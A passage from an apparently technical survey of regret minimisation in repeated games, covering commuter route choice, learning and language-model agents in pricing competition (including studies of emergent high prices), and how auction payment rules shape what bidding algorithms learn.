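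The median imitation regret was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean about 6 minutes, on an average journey of around 29 minutes. These figures leave out the fastest student in each group, whose imitation regret is zero by definition. About 94 per cent of students who used the same means of transport every day also kept to the same route. In nearly half of the cases where the same group appeared on more than one day, the same student was the fastest each time.

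Imitation regret differs from external regret in two ways. It compares each student with the fastest student each day, who may take a different route from one day to the next, rather than with a single fixed route, and this tends to make it larger. It also ignores any route that nobody in the group took, which tends to make it smaller. Students may also prefer a cheaper or cooler route, or one they can share with friends. Most of them kept to one route, which suggests that their behaviour had settled, but habit could produce the same pattern even if a faster route were available.

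*How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), an earlier paper on the same data, describes the students' choices as nearly optimal, but its figures are less clear. It reports that 95 per cent of students had a regret of at most 22 minutes, which is a high limit for a 29-minute journey, though sensor errors may account for some of the largest values.

Monnot and colleagues also compared total travel time with the times that Google Directions gave for the best routes. The ratio was between 1.11 and 1.22 overall. It was about 1 for public transport, and for cars it ranged from 1.40, using Google's times for heavy traffic, to 1.94, using its times for light traffic. They call this ratio an empirical price of anarchy. However, Google's times are for one traveller facing existing traffic, whereas the price of anarchy compares total travel time with the lowest total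 that everyone could achieve by coordinating.

### Regret in a game played once

Some researchers use "regret" for a rule about a single decision. In *Iterated Regret Minimization*, Halpern and Pass (2013) consider players who do not know what their opponent will do and keep only the actions whose largest possible regret is smallest. The players then assume that their opponents have done the same, and repeat the calculation with the remaining actions. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two people each ask for between \$2 and \$100. Both receive the lower amount, but if the amounts differ, the lower bidder gets a bonus of \$2 and the higher bidder pays a penalty of \$2. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to ask for \$2. Under Halpern and Pass's rule, the first step leaves the requests from \$96 to \$100, each with a largest possible regret of \$3, and the second step leaves only \$97. When 51 game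 theorists submitted strategies for this game, 45 named a single amount. Of those 45, 33 asked for \$95 or more and only 3 asked for \$2. The most successful request was \$97. Other experiments have found that requests fall as the bonus and penalty grow, which the rule also predicts, while the Nash equilibrium stays at \$2. The players have no past rounds to learn from, so this evidence supports a different concept from the one in the theorems on repeated play.

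## Do AI agents minimise regret?

Researchers can sometimes tell from an AI agent's program whether it minimises regret. If a firm's agent runs multiplicative weights, a theorem guarantees that its regret will vanish. Many agents are instead reinforcement learners, which have no such guarantee against opponents who adapt, or language models. Nobody designed language models to have low regret, so researchers have to measure it.

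### Learning algorithms in a pricing game

Even a guarantee of low regret may take a long time to affect behaviour. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), seven learning algorithms competed in pairs for ten million periods. Two sellers offered the same product, and all customers bought from whichever seller charged less. Undercutting the rival is nearly always profitable in such a market, so equilibrium prices are close to cost. Two algorithms that could work out what every price would have earned reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods. Pairs that learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000 periods.

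A guarantee also holds only under certain conditions. One of the seven, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the action whose average payoff could plausibly be the highest, given the payoffs so far. Its regret vanishes when each action's payoffs are drawn from a fixed distribution, but this condition fails when a rival is also learning. After ten million periods, two UCB sellers were still setting prices about 93 per cent of the way from cost to the highest permitted price.

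Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, estimates the total future payoff of each action in each situation. It too assumes an unchanging environment, which is false when a rival is also learning. Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that Q-learning sellers could sustain prices above the equilibrium without communicating. Later work, which Bichler and colleagues summarise, traced such results to particular conditions, including how the algorithms explore, how the experimenter sets their parameters, and whether both sellers use the same algorithm. Taking future payoffs into account is not enough to keep prices high. PPO, another reinforcement-learning method that maximises total reward, moved to competitive prices in five of its seven pairings.

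### Language models in 2026

Bichler and colleagues also tested language models in this market. In one version, the model received a summary of its own results every 25 periods and returned a probability for each price. Over 2,000 periods, it earned 71 to 72 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit against each of four learning algorithms, two of which have vanishing regret against any opponent. It gained this share mostly by undercutting the algorithms while they were still exploring.

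A seller can beat its rival and still have high regret. Suppose costs are zero and the rival always charges 10. A seller who charges 3 takes all the profit, but would have earned three times as much by charging 9.

Bichler and colleagues fitted a simple algorithm to the model's decisions. The algorithm favours recently profitable prices, changes its probabilities slowly, and rarely tries prices above its usual range. It reproduced the model's final prices better than any alternative they tried, but it is not a no-regret algorithm, because its total regret grows in proportion to time against some fixed sequences of rival prices.

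A cruder rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a seller always charges 1 less than its rival's last price, and the rival alternates between 10 and 2. The seller then charges 9 when the rival charges 2, and 1 when the rival charges 10, so it earns 0.5 per period on average. Always charging 9 would have earned 4.5 per period, so the seller's regret stays at 4 per period however long the game lasts.

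The fitted algorithm imitates one way of using a language model, so its failures are only indirect evidence about the model itself. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests language models more directly. In its task, several experts each predict a yes-or-no outcome, and the learner tries to do as well as the best of them. Qwen-3-14B and DeepSeek-V3, which kept written notes between rounds, both had higher regret than a much smaller network trained for the task. Both language models date from before 2026, so the result may not hold for the newest ones.

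The design of language models allows low regret. They are transformers, networks that combine pieces of information using weights proportional to the exponential of a score. If each expert's score is a constant times its number of correct predictions, these weights are exactly the probabilities used by the multiplicative weights algorithm. Anand and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can run the whole algorithm, storing the scores in a single vector. An ordinary language model could in principle do the same, but its training does not require it to.

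### The first regret tests

Most methods for measuring a language model's regret go back to *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and several weaker models of the time. Before each round, the model received each action's loss in every previous round and then assigned a probability to each action. The prompt did not mention regret.

No finite experiment can show that average regret goes to zero, so Park and colleagues used two statistical tests. The first checks whether average regret falls in more than half of the rounds. For the second, they fit a curve of the form $t^{\beta}$ to total regret after $t$ rounds and take $\beta < 1$ as a sign of low regret.

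A learner can pass both tests even if its average regret never vanishes. Suppose its total regret after $t$ rounds is $5+0.3t$. Its average regret, $0.3+5/t$, falls in every round but never drops below 0.3. Over 500 rounds the fitted exponent is also below 1, because the initial loss of 5 raises early regret proportionally more than later regret.

By these standards the models usually did well, both against generated sequences of losses and in repeated games with two to four players. GPT-4's regret was sometimes lower than that of standard no-regret algorithms. In the longest test, which ran for 500 rounds, GPT-4o saw only each action's total loss. The table compares GPT-4o's exponents with those of follow the regularised leader and follow the perturbed leader. The latter adds random noise to each action's past total loss and picks the action with the lowest result.

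| How losses were generated | GPT-4o | Regularised leader | Perturbed leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Independent draws, Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Sine wave | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

An exponent of 0.85 means average regret falls as $t^{-0.15}$, so halving it takes about 100 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for an exponent of 0.5.

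Park and colleagues also found simple sequences on which GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed both tests. GPT-4 did well when the better of two actions alternated, a pattern on which follow the leader does badly, because it detected the alternation. It no longer did well when Park and colleagues added noise to the losses.

In the other failure, an adversary saw the model's probabilities, then assigned a loss of 10 to the more likely of two actions and 0 to the other. This adversary is a version of the one that defeats every deterministic rule. As before, one of the two actions would have lost at most half the maximum, here 5 per round, so a model that usually gives one action a probability of 80 per cent has regret of at least 3 per round.

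Newer models may well detect the pattern in the noisy alternation. But better prediction does not help against the adversary, because the loss depends on the model's own probabilities. The model can limit its loss only by keeping those probabilities close to even.

### Training a model to have low regret

Park and colleagues suggest why models trained only to predict text might have low regret. Suppose the training text contains noisy observations of how good various options are, followed by the option that was actually best. Under certain assumptions about the noise, a model that learns to predict such text behaves like the follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm. When they fitted this algorithm to GPT-4's choices, it predicted the choices well on the sequences where regret was low, but not on the two where GPT-4 failed.

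*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and Schneider, 2026) studies a model that predicts an opponent's next action and then plays an approximate best response. Some training data lead to high regret. But if the model can take the whole history into account, a very small change to its predictions can always guarantee low regret, with almost no loss of accuracy.

A developer can also train a model directly for low regret. Park and colleagues propose a training objective called regret-loss. Training generates many random sequences of losses, computes the model's regret on each, and adjusts the model to reduce it, giving more weight to the sequences with the highest regret. This requires no labels for the right action. They prove that, for a network with a single simplified layer, the best solution is a form of follow the regularised leader. Transformers trained this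 way did about as well as that algorithm on both sequences on which GPT-4 had done badly, though GPT-4 still had lower regret in randomly generated games.

*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the method to swap regret. The trained network contains several parallel units, each of which minimises external regret, much as in Blum and Mansour's construction. These experiments and proofs concern small networks, and a large language model trained for many other purposes might not minimise regret in the same way.

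### The form of the history

A language model learns about past rounds only from its prompt, so the person who writes the prompt partly determines how it learns. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) tested this in a repeated routing game that people had already played in a laboratory. Copies of one model each chose a route through a small road network, where a road became slower as more copies used it. The network was the standard example of Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone's journey longer in equilibrium.

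The researchers varied three features of the history shown to agents and tested all eight combinations. Play was closer to equilibrium when agents saw a summary instead of the full conversation, and when they saw how much better the best route would have been instead of just their own payoff. Agents also changed routes less often when they saw only their own past choices rather than everyone's.

The second result may be due to the extra information as much as to the wording. An agent that sees only its own payoff is in the harder bandit setting, and telling it the gap gives it part of the missing information.

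Summarising the history does not always help. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sequence in which the better action alternated for a while and then stayed the same. Its regret was negative with the full history, but much higher than that of the standard algorithms with only the totals. The likely reason is that totals hide the order of events, which matters little when many drivers need to settle into steady proportions but is essential for recognising a pattern.

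### Regret as a price of cooperation

An agent can reason well and still have high regret. In the prisoner's dilemma below, each player can cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose two agents cooperate in every round, and each would respond to a defection by defecting for the next three rounds. Each earns 3 per round. Regret is calculated as if the other agent would have kept cooperating, so always defecting counts as earning 5 per round. Each agent therefore has a regret of 2 per round, however many rounds they play.

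But an agent that actually always defected would earn 5 in the first round, 0 in the next three while its opponent retaliated, then 5 again when its opponent returned to cooperation. Its average would be 1.25. The agents' regret is 2 even though switching to the benchmark strategy of always defecting would lower their average payoff by 1.75 per round. Some researchers instead use policy regret, which compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned from different actions if its opponent had reacted to them.

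An agent with low regret therefore cannot cooperate steadily in this game. Defecting is a dominant action that always earns at least 2 more than cooperating, so by the earlier bound an agent with regret of 0.1 can cooperate in at most 5 per cent of rounds.

A threat works only if enough rounds remain to carry it out. If the game continues after each round with probability $\delta$, a single defection gains 2 at once but loses 3 in each of the next three rounds, provided the defector also defects during the retaliation. Cooperation is worthwhile when $3(\delta+\delta^2+\delta^3)\ge 2$, which holds when $\delta$ is at least about 0.42. If the players know which round is the last, defection in that round can't be punished. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, found that GPT-4o and other models of that period moved towards defection near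 the end of ten-round games.

In one case from the pricing experiments of Bichler and colleagues, regret was clearly profitable. A language model competed against a simple rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step otherwise. From the third period on, the model charged the same price as the rule. They split the customers, which counted as a sale under the rule, so both prices rose together until they reached the maximum in period 21. After that, a slightly lower price would have earned the model almost twice as much if the rule's prices had stayed the same, but the rule would have lowered its price after losing sales.

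### Equilibria of the repeated game

If agents think about how others will respond, the natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which a strategy is a plan for reacting to every possible history. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studies "reasonably reasoning" agents, which update their beliefs about their opponents' strategies by Bayes' rule and, after some finite time, play an almost optimal plan given those beliefs. Kang proves that if all agents behave this way and learn to predict the path of play, their play eventually resembles an approximate equilibrium of the rest of the game. Kang also argues that language models do this approximately, by guessing an opponent's strategy and responding to the guess.

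The theorem's main assumption is that an agent's initial beliefs do not rule out anything that can happen. In the version that Kang applies to language models, the agent guesses the opponent's strategy from a finite list, which must contain the true one. The agent must also be able to tell the strategies apart whenever the difference affects its best plan. All actions must be public, which excludes sealed-bid auctions where losing bids stay secret. The theorem also excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies.

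Kang tested the theory on copies of one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five games: the prisoner's dilemma above, a coordination game, a game of price promotions, a game in which a helper decides whether to support someone who may not work, and a game in which a seller chooses a product's quality. The model chose its actions in one of three ways: it answered directly, predicted the opponent's next action and responded to it, or guessed the opponent's whole strategy and simulated several plans against that guess. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds. The table shows the percentage of play in rounds 190 to 200 that matched an equilibrium, as a range across the five games.

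| Procedure | Any equilibrium | A given cooperative equilibrium | The same, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 100 (0 in one game) | 0 | 0–10 |
| Predict next action | 100 | 0 | 0–15 |
| Guess strategy and plan | 100 | 99.5–100 | 73–79 |

The criterion in the first column is easy to meet because it covers both equilibria of the single game and the actions played in a cooperative equilibrium. So two agents that cooperate count as being in equilibrium even if neither would punish a defection.

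In the other two columns, the prompt described the cooperative strategy and told the agent to expect its opponent to follow it. The list of strategies was short and suited to the game, and a procedure outside the model compared the plans. The results show that a model with this help can carry out a cooperative plan, but that looking one round ahead is not enough. Whether independently built agents would find such a plan by themselves remains untested. In a real market, a firm rarely has a complete list of the strategies its rivals might use.

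The cooperative outcomes also differ in how much regret they involve:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, both players have regret of 2 per round.
- In the quality game, the seller earns 3 from good products and would earn 4 from bad ones if the buyer kept buying, so its regret is 1. The buyer has none.
- In the coordination game, the players take turns at their preferred outcome. Each action is a best response to the other's, so neither has any regret.

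Kang's theorem does not determine which of these situations will arise. Always defecting is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with zero regret and a payoff of 0 instead of 3. Predicting that agents reach an equilibrium of the repeated game, rather than that they have low regret, allows for cooperation but still leaves a wide range of possible outcomes.

### High prices without instructions to collude

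The same contrast appears when language models set prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that these agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and that small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high the prices went. A language model can start setting prices without the long training that Q-learning sellers need. That training, and the possibility that competitors could exploit the sellers, had made the earlier results on Q-learning seem less relevant to real markets, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts.

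Bichler and colleagues reproduced these high prices using a similar design, in which the model sees the raw history, including its rival's prices, and sets one price per period. Prices also stayed high when the two products were identical. But prices fell almost to cost when the competitors were two copies of the version that received summaries every 25 periods. Further tests in a market with differentiated products suggested that the information the model received mattered more than the form of its answer. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the raw history with summaries lowered prices the most, while asking for probabilities instead of a single price had little effect.

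The models' written notes fit this explanation, though they may not reflect how a model reaches its decision. When the models were given raw histories and rival prices were visible, 96 to 99 per cent of the notes discussed the rival, for example how to avoid a price war. When the models were given summaries and rival prices were hidden, only 3 to 6 per cent did.

Steady high prices imply high regret when the products are identical. If costs are zero and both sellers charge the maximum price of 1, each gets half the customers and earns 0.5. A fixed price of 0.95 would have earned 0.95 against a rival charging 1, so each seller's regret is at least 0.45.

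This also makes such a seller vulnerable. In one test, the model kept its price high against a learning algorithm that took its rival's prices into account. The algorithm priced one or two steps below the model and took 71 per cent of the profit over 300 periods. The model stopped keeping its price high after about 200 periods, and both prices fell. This problem does not arise in many experiments because they match a model with a copy of itself. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most earlier studies assume identical or nearly identical agents, unlike those that would meet in a real market.

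Poor performance can also cause high regret. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), a benchmark comparing language-model sellers with standard learning algorithms, identifies sellers that bid at cost, give up, or barely adjust when buyers' preferences change. Regret alone doesn't distinguish these sellers from ones that deliberately keep prices high.

Nor do high prices always imply high regret. Suppose the two sellers always charge the same price as each other, but this common price varies from round to round. It is never below $1/e$, about 0.37, and it exceeds any $p$ between $1/e$ and 1 with probability $1/(ep)$. The average price is $2/e$, or about 0.74, so each seller earns $1/e$ per round. A seller who always charged some fixed $p$ in this range would win only when the common price was higher, and would earn

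$$p\cdot\frac{1}{ep}=\frac1e,$$

which is no improvement. Both sellers have zero regret at an average price almost three quarters of the way from cost to the maximum.

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) uses a coarse correlated equilibrium with high prices to show that low external regret does not rule out collusive outcomes. In its simulations, however, multiplicative weights reached competitive prices. Low swap regret would rule out this equilibrium, because each seller could have almost doubled its profit by slightly undercutting every price it charged, which gives it a swap regret of about 0.37 per round.

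## How does an auction's payment rule change what learners do?

In the earlier example, two advertisers with values of 1 and 0.5 each have an agent that bids for them in a long series of auctions. Bids come in steps of 0.01, no agent bids above its user's value, and a coin toss settles ties. Learning agents can produce quite different results under the first-price and second-price rules, although economists would usually predict that the first advertiser wins and pays about 0.5 under both. The rule also affects how much an analyst needs to know about the agents to predict the price.

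### Second price: the right winner at a low price

In a second-price auction, an agent's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding the true value is weakly dominant.

This makes the winner easy to predict. If the agent with the higher value (the "high" agent) had bid 1 throughout, it would have earned the same in every auction it won. It would have earned at least 0.5 more in every auction it lost, because the other ("low") agent never bids above 0.5. With regret of at most $r$, the high agent therefore loses at most a fraction $2r$ of the auctions, or 2 per cent if $r=0.01$.

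However, low regret does not determine the price. If the high agent always bids above 0.5, no bid earns the low agent more than zero, so it has no regret at any bid from 0 to 0.5. The winner pays the low agent's bid, so low regret allows any average price in that range.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove what happens when both agents use multiplicative weights:

1. The low agent starts with equal weights on its 51 possible bids. No other bid ever earns it more than 0.5 does, so the probability of bidding 0.5 never falls below 1/51.
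2. Whenever the low agent bids 0.5, the high agent would have earned 0.5 from any higher bid and nothing from any lower one. This keeps happening, so the high agent's weight on bids of 0.5 or less shrinks geometrically. The expected number of auctions in which it makes such a bid is therefore finite.
3. In all other auctions, every bid the low agent could make loses. All its bids earn zero, so their relative weights stay the same. The low agent stops learning while it is still using every bid from 0 to 0.5.
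4. The high agent's bids above 0.5 always earn the same as each other, so it ends up choosing among them uniformly.

If the low agent's weights were exactly equal, the average price would be 0.25. In the opening auctions, a higher bid sometimes wins when a lower one would have lost, so the low agent ends up with somewhat more weight on higher bids. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, the average price was about 0.27. A lower learning rate would not bring the average price closer to 0.5, because the opening phase would last longer but each auction in it would change the weights by less.

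Simulations with follow the perturbed leader and of a generalised second-price auction with two slots gave similar results. The seller loses nearly half the expected revenue, although neither agent has any regret. Because the price depends on what the agents happened to learn early on, a user may be able to influence the price by misreporting their value to their own agent.

### How early exploration restores truthful bids

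The low agent underbids because it had few chances to learn that higher bids are better. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that get many more such chances. Each agent first bids at random for a fixed number of auctions, then switches to a mean-based algorithm, which almost never picks a bid that has clearly done worse than another so far. Each bidder's value also changes at random from one auction to the next. Feng and colleagues prove that if the initial period of random bidding is long enough, each agent bids its true value with high probability in every later auction.

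While rivals bid at random, their bids often fall where bidding the true value earns more than some other bid. The true value therefore builds up a lead over every other bid, and later auctions cannot reduce it, because bidding the true value never earns less. The lead keeps growing after the exploration phase because even truthful rivals make bids of every size when their values keep changing.

The last step fails when values are fixed, so the theorem does not cover the two advertisers. Exploration would still help them, as a rough calculation shows. While the high agent bids at random between 0 and 1, a bid of 0.5 earns the low agent on average $(0.5-b)^2/2$ more per auction than a bid of $b$. If the low agent uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.01 and explores for $T_0$ auctions, its weight on $b$, relative to its weight on 0.5, becomes about

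$$\exp\!\Big(-0.01\,T_0\,\frac{(0.5-b)^2}{2}\Big).$$

The low agent's average bid, and hence the price, would be about 0.42 after 10,000 exploratory auctions and about 0.48 after 100,000. The high agent still wins almost every auction after this exploration, so the low agent's weights still freeze, but much closer to the truthful bid.

For two bidders and ten equally likely values, Feng and colleagues' bound guarantees truthful bids with 95 per cent probability only after nearly six million exploratory auctions. Their simulated agents learned much faster.

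### First price: what low regret allows

Under the first-price rule, the high agent has a reason to bid just above its rival. In the Nash equilibrium, the low agent bids about 0.5 and the high agent slightly more. This gives the same winner and nearly the same price as truthful bidding in a second-price auction, and Kolumbus and Nisan call it the second-price outcome.

Low swap regret is enough to predict that the high agent wins and pays at least about 0.5. *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) proves that in every correlated equilibrium, a bidder with the highest value wins and pays at least the second-highest value. If the price were sometimes lower, one of the two bidders with the highest values would win at most half of the auctions with the lowest prices. Whenever that bidder would have bid in this low range, it could bid just above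 the range instead, winning all these auctions and paying only slightly more in the ones it was already winning.

This argument relies on changing only the low bids. A bidder that compares its record only with fixed bids does not consider that change, so low external regret allows other outcomes. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, both bidders have a value of 1. Their bids always match, at 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, each in a quarter of the auctions. The average price is 0.4575. Each agent wins half the time, so it earns $(1-0.4575)/2$, or about 0.271 per auction. The table shows the fixed bids that come closest to matching this.

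| Fixed bid | Share of auctions won | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25% | 0.2475 |
| 0.47 | 50% | 0.2650 |
| 0.65 | 75% | 0.2625 |
| 0.74 | 100% | 0.2600 |

With finer steps these payoffs would be slightly higher, but none could exceed 0.27. The record is therefore a CCE, and neither agent has any regret, although the seller receives less than half of what each bidder would be willing to pay. The agents do have swap regret, because if one of them added 0.01 to each of its bids, it would win every auction and earn 0.5325, almost twice as much.

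Feldman and colleagues work out how low the seller's revenue can fall. Suppose $n$ bidders all have a value of 1, and let $R$ be the average price. The bidders' payoffs add up to $1-R$, so at least one bidder earns no more than $\alpha=(1-R)/n$. Let $F(x)$ be the share of auctions with a price of at most $x$. By always bidding just above $x$, this bidder would win at least that share of auctions, so zero regret requires $(1-x)F(x)\le\alpha$ for every $x$. This limits how often the price can be low, and so gives a lower bound on the average price:

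$$R\;\ge\;\int_0^{1-\alpha}\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{1-x}\Big)dx\;=\;1-\alpha+\alpha\ln\alpha.$$

Substituting $R=1-n\alpha$ gives $\alpha\le e^{-(n-1)}$, and therefore

$$R\;\ge\;1-\frac{n}{e^{\,n-1}}.$$

The seller is therefore guaranteed 26 per cent of the bidders' common value with two bidders, 59 per cent with three, 80 per cent with four and 91 per cent with five. These bounds are exact. In the worst case with two bidders, both always make the same bid, drawn from a distribution that just satisfies the condition on $F$. This case mirrors the earlier example of two sellers who keep prices high with zero regret, with 1 minus the auction price in place of the sellers' price. When the bidders' values differ, the seller is still guaranteed at least 26 per cent of the second-highest value.

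Low external regret also allows a bidder who doesn't have the highest value to win. Feldman and colleagues prove that welfare is at least 81 per cent of the maximum when nobody bids above their own value, up from the earlier guarantee of 63 per cent. In the worst case, the second-highest value is about 73 per cent of the highest, and the bidder with the highest value wins 32 per cent of the auctions.

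The advertisers' values are further apart, which helps a little. Applying Feldman and colleagues' construction to values of 1 and 0.5 gives a CCE in which both agents always make the same bid and the price is at most $x$ with probability

$$F(x)=\min\Big\{\frac{0.134}{0.5-x},\ \frac{0.5}{1-x}\Big\}.$$

The low agent wins 31 per cent of the auctions, and the average price is 0.21. Welfare is 84 per cent of the maximum, the lowest level possible with zero regret given the agents' values. Low regret therefore predicts the winner much less reliably under the first-price rule than under the second-price rule, where the high agent had to win almost every auction.

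### First price: what mean-based agents learn

The second-price outcome becomes much more likely if the agents are mean-based. They would not keep repeating the four pairs of bids in the example, because bidding 0.01 does better than bidding 0 against the rival's bid of 0 and no worse against the others. Each agent would soon stop bidding 0, and would then stop bidding 0.46, the lowest remaining bid, for the same reason.

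Kolumbus and Nisan extend this reasoning to all first-price auctions with two mean-based bidders. If play converges, the agents cannot keep using a bid that is weakly dominated against the bids their rival still uses. For the two advertisers, compare the lowest bids that the agents keep using, and suppose the high agent's is below 0.48:

- If the two lowest bids are equal, an agent that raises its own by 0.01 wins outright where it would have tied, so the lowest bid is dominated.
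- If the high agent's lowest bid is below the low agent's, it always loses. But the high agent could always win and make a profit by bidding slightly more than 0.5, so the losing bid is dominated.
- If the low agent's lowest bid is below the high agent's, it always loses. But the low agent could make a profit by bidding 0.48 whenever the high agent makes its lowest bid, so the losing bid is again dominated.

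The high agent therefore never bids below 0.48 in the long run. It also has no reason to bid more than 0.51, because 0.51 already wins every auction. The average price must lie between 0.48 and 0.51. The high agent can lose at most about 4 per cent of the auctions, because if it lost more, it would have done better by always bidding 0.51.

This result depends on the assumption that play converges. The agents did converge in simulations, though very slowly when their values were equal. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that multiplicative-weights agents always converge.

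Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, prove convergence in some cases instead of assuming it. They consider any number of bidders, with fixed values and bids in whole numbers, and the result depends on how many bidders share the highest value. Take two bidders who both have a value of 10 and never bid more than 9. Let $P(b)$ be the fraction of past auctions in which the rival bid $b$. The average payoff from bidding 1 exceeds the average payoff from bidding 0 by

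$$4P(0)+4.5P(1).$$

If this lead is large, a mean-based agent almost never bids 0. If the lead is small, the rival has rarely bid 0 or 1, so a bid of 0 almost never wins. The agent still avoids 0 in this case, because a bid of 9 always wins or ties and so has a clearly better record. Once both agents have stopped bidding 0, the same argument applies to 1, and so on up to 7.

This leaves bids of 8 and 9. Two agents who both bid 8 win half the time and make a profit of 2 when they win, so each earns 1 on average. Bidding 9 would win every time but make a profit of only 1, so neither agent gains by changing. With three agents bidding 8, each earns only 2/3 and would rather bid 9. Deng and colleagues' results follow this pattern:

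- With at least three top bidders, their agents almost surely end up bidding 9, in both time-average play and current play.
- With two, time-average play settles on either 8 or 9, and the same algorithm can reach different prices in different runs. If there is also a bidder with a value of 9, only 9 is possible. When play settles on 8, some mean-based agents still return to 9 from time to time.
- With only one, play may not converge to a Nash equilibrium at all.

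The two advertisers belong to the last group, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence for them. But bidders can fail to reach a Nash equilibrium without changing the winner or the price. In Deng and colleagues' example, three bidders with values of 10, 7 and 7 use follow the leader. The first always bids 7, while the other two cycle through the bids (6, 1), (1, 6) and (1, 1). In every third auction the first bidder could have won with a bid of 2, so play is not in equilibrium. The first bidder still wins every auction at a price of 7, as it would in a second-price auction with truthful bids, and no fixed bid would have earned it more.

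First-price payments can also cause lasting price cycles when there is more than one item. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction for two advertising slots, where the second slot gets half as many clicks as the first. Both bidders valued a click in the first slot at 1. Their agents repeatedly outbid each other until the bids reached 0.5. At that point, one agent did better by bidding zero and taking the second slot almost for free, and then the climb began again. The two agents' bids stayed close together. Each agent earned about 0.52 per auction, slightly more than the 0.5 it would earn in the Nash equilibrium, and the seller earned correspondingly less.

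### How many auctions the seller has to wait

Long-run results are of little use to a seller if they take too many auctions to appear. In Deng and colleagues' proof, each further bid that the agents learn to avoid multiplies the time needed by at least $8NV$, where $N$ is the number of bidders and $V$ is the highest possible value. With three bidders and a highest value of 10, that factor is 240. Real agents may learn much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

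Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, give an explicit rate for bidders with low swap regret. Bids are multiples of $1/k$ between 0 and 1, and no bidder bids above its value. If every bidder has swap regret of at most $\epsilon$ per auction, then the average price is at least

$$v_2-\frac3k-C\,k^2\epsilon,$$

where $v_2$ is the second-highest value and $C$ is a constant. The bidders don't need to be mean-based, and play does not need to converge. Earlier arguments for exact correlated equilibria can also cover small amounts of swap regret, but then the last term grows faster than any fixed power of $k$.

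To prove the bound, Ipsen and Skoulakis set up a linear programme for the lowest revenue consistent with the bidders' swap regret. Any feasible solution to the dual gives a lower bound on this revenue, so they only had to find one that gives the bound they wanted.

Swap regret has to be very small because it is multiplied by $k^2$. With steps of 0.01, $k$ is 100, so a swap regret of 0.00001 could reduce the guaranteed price by 0.1 if $C$ is 1. Bidders with the best swap regret achievable against arbitrary opponents need on the order of $k^5/\delta^2$ auctions to bring the last term down to $\delta$. For $\delta=0.05$, that is about four trillion auctions, ignoring constants. If all bidders use some newer algorithms that learn faster against each other, they need only on the order of $k^2n/\delta$ auctions, ignoring logarithms, or about 400,000 for two bidders.

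In Ipsen and Skoulakis's experiments, play approached equilibrium faster than the bound guarantees, so the factor $k^2$ may be too pessimistic. They give an example in which swap regret of $\epsilon$ costs the seller an amount of order $\epsilon$, so the true worst case lies between order $\epsilon$ and order $k^2\epsilon$.

### When values change from auction to auction

An advertiser's value for a slot may depend on who is looking at the page, so it can change from one auction to the next. The standard model assumes that each bidder knows its own value and that all values are independent draws from the same distribution. A strategy is a rule that gives a bid for each value, and a Nash equilibrium in such rules is called a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. In the equilibrium of a first-price auction with two bidders, each bids the average of its rival's value, given that the rival's value is lower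 than its own. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, each bids half its value.

A learning agent can keep a separate record for each value its user might have. It has low regret if, for every value, no fixed bid would have done much better on average. When all agents have low regret, their play is close to a Bayesian CCE, a joint distribution over bidding rules under which no bidder gains by switching to a fixed bid for any of its values.

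In *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, Ahunbay and Bichler (2024) ask when the Bayes-Nash equilibrium is the only Bayesian CCE. They compare the first-price auction with the all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays its own bid. Their theorems cover agents who all use the same smooth bidding rule in each round, although the rule may change between rounds.

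- If bids always rise strictly with value, the equilibrium is the only Bayesian CCE in both auctions.
- If bidders with different values may make the same bid, the equilibrium remains unique in the all-pay auction under mild conditions. In the first-price auction, it is unique if the cumulative distribution of values is strictly concave, which means that lower values are more common than higher ones.

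The second case matters more in practice, because Ahunbay and Bichler know of no learning algorithm that restricts itself to strictly increasing bids. The normal distribution does not satisfy the concavity condition.

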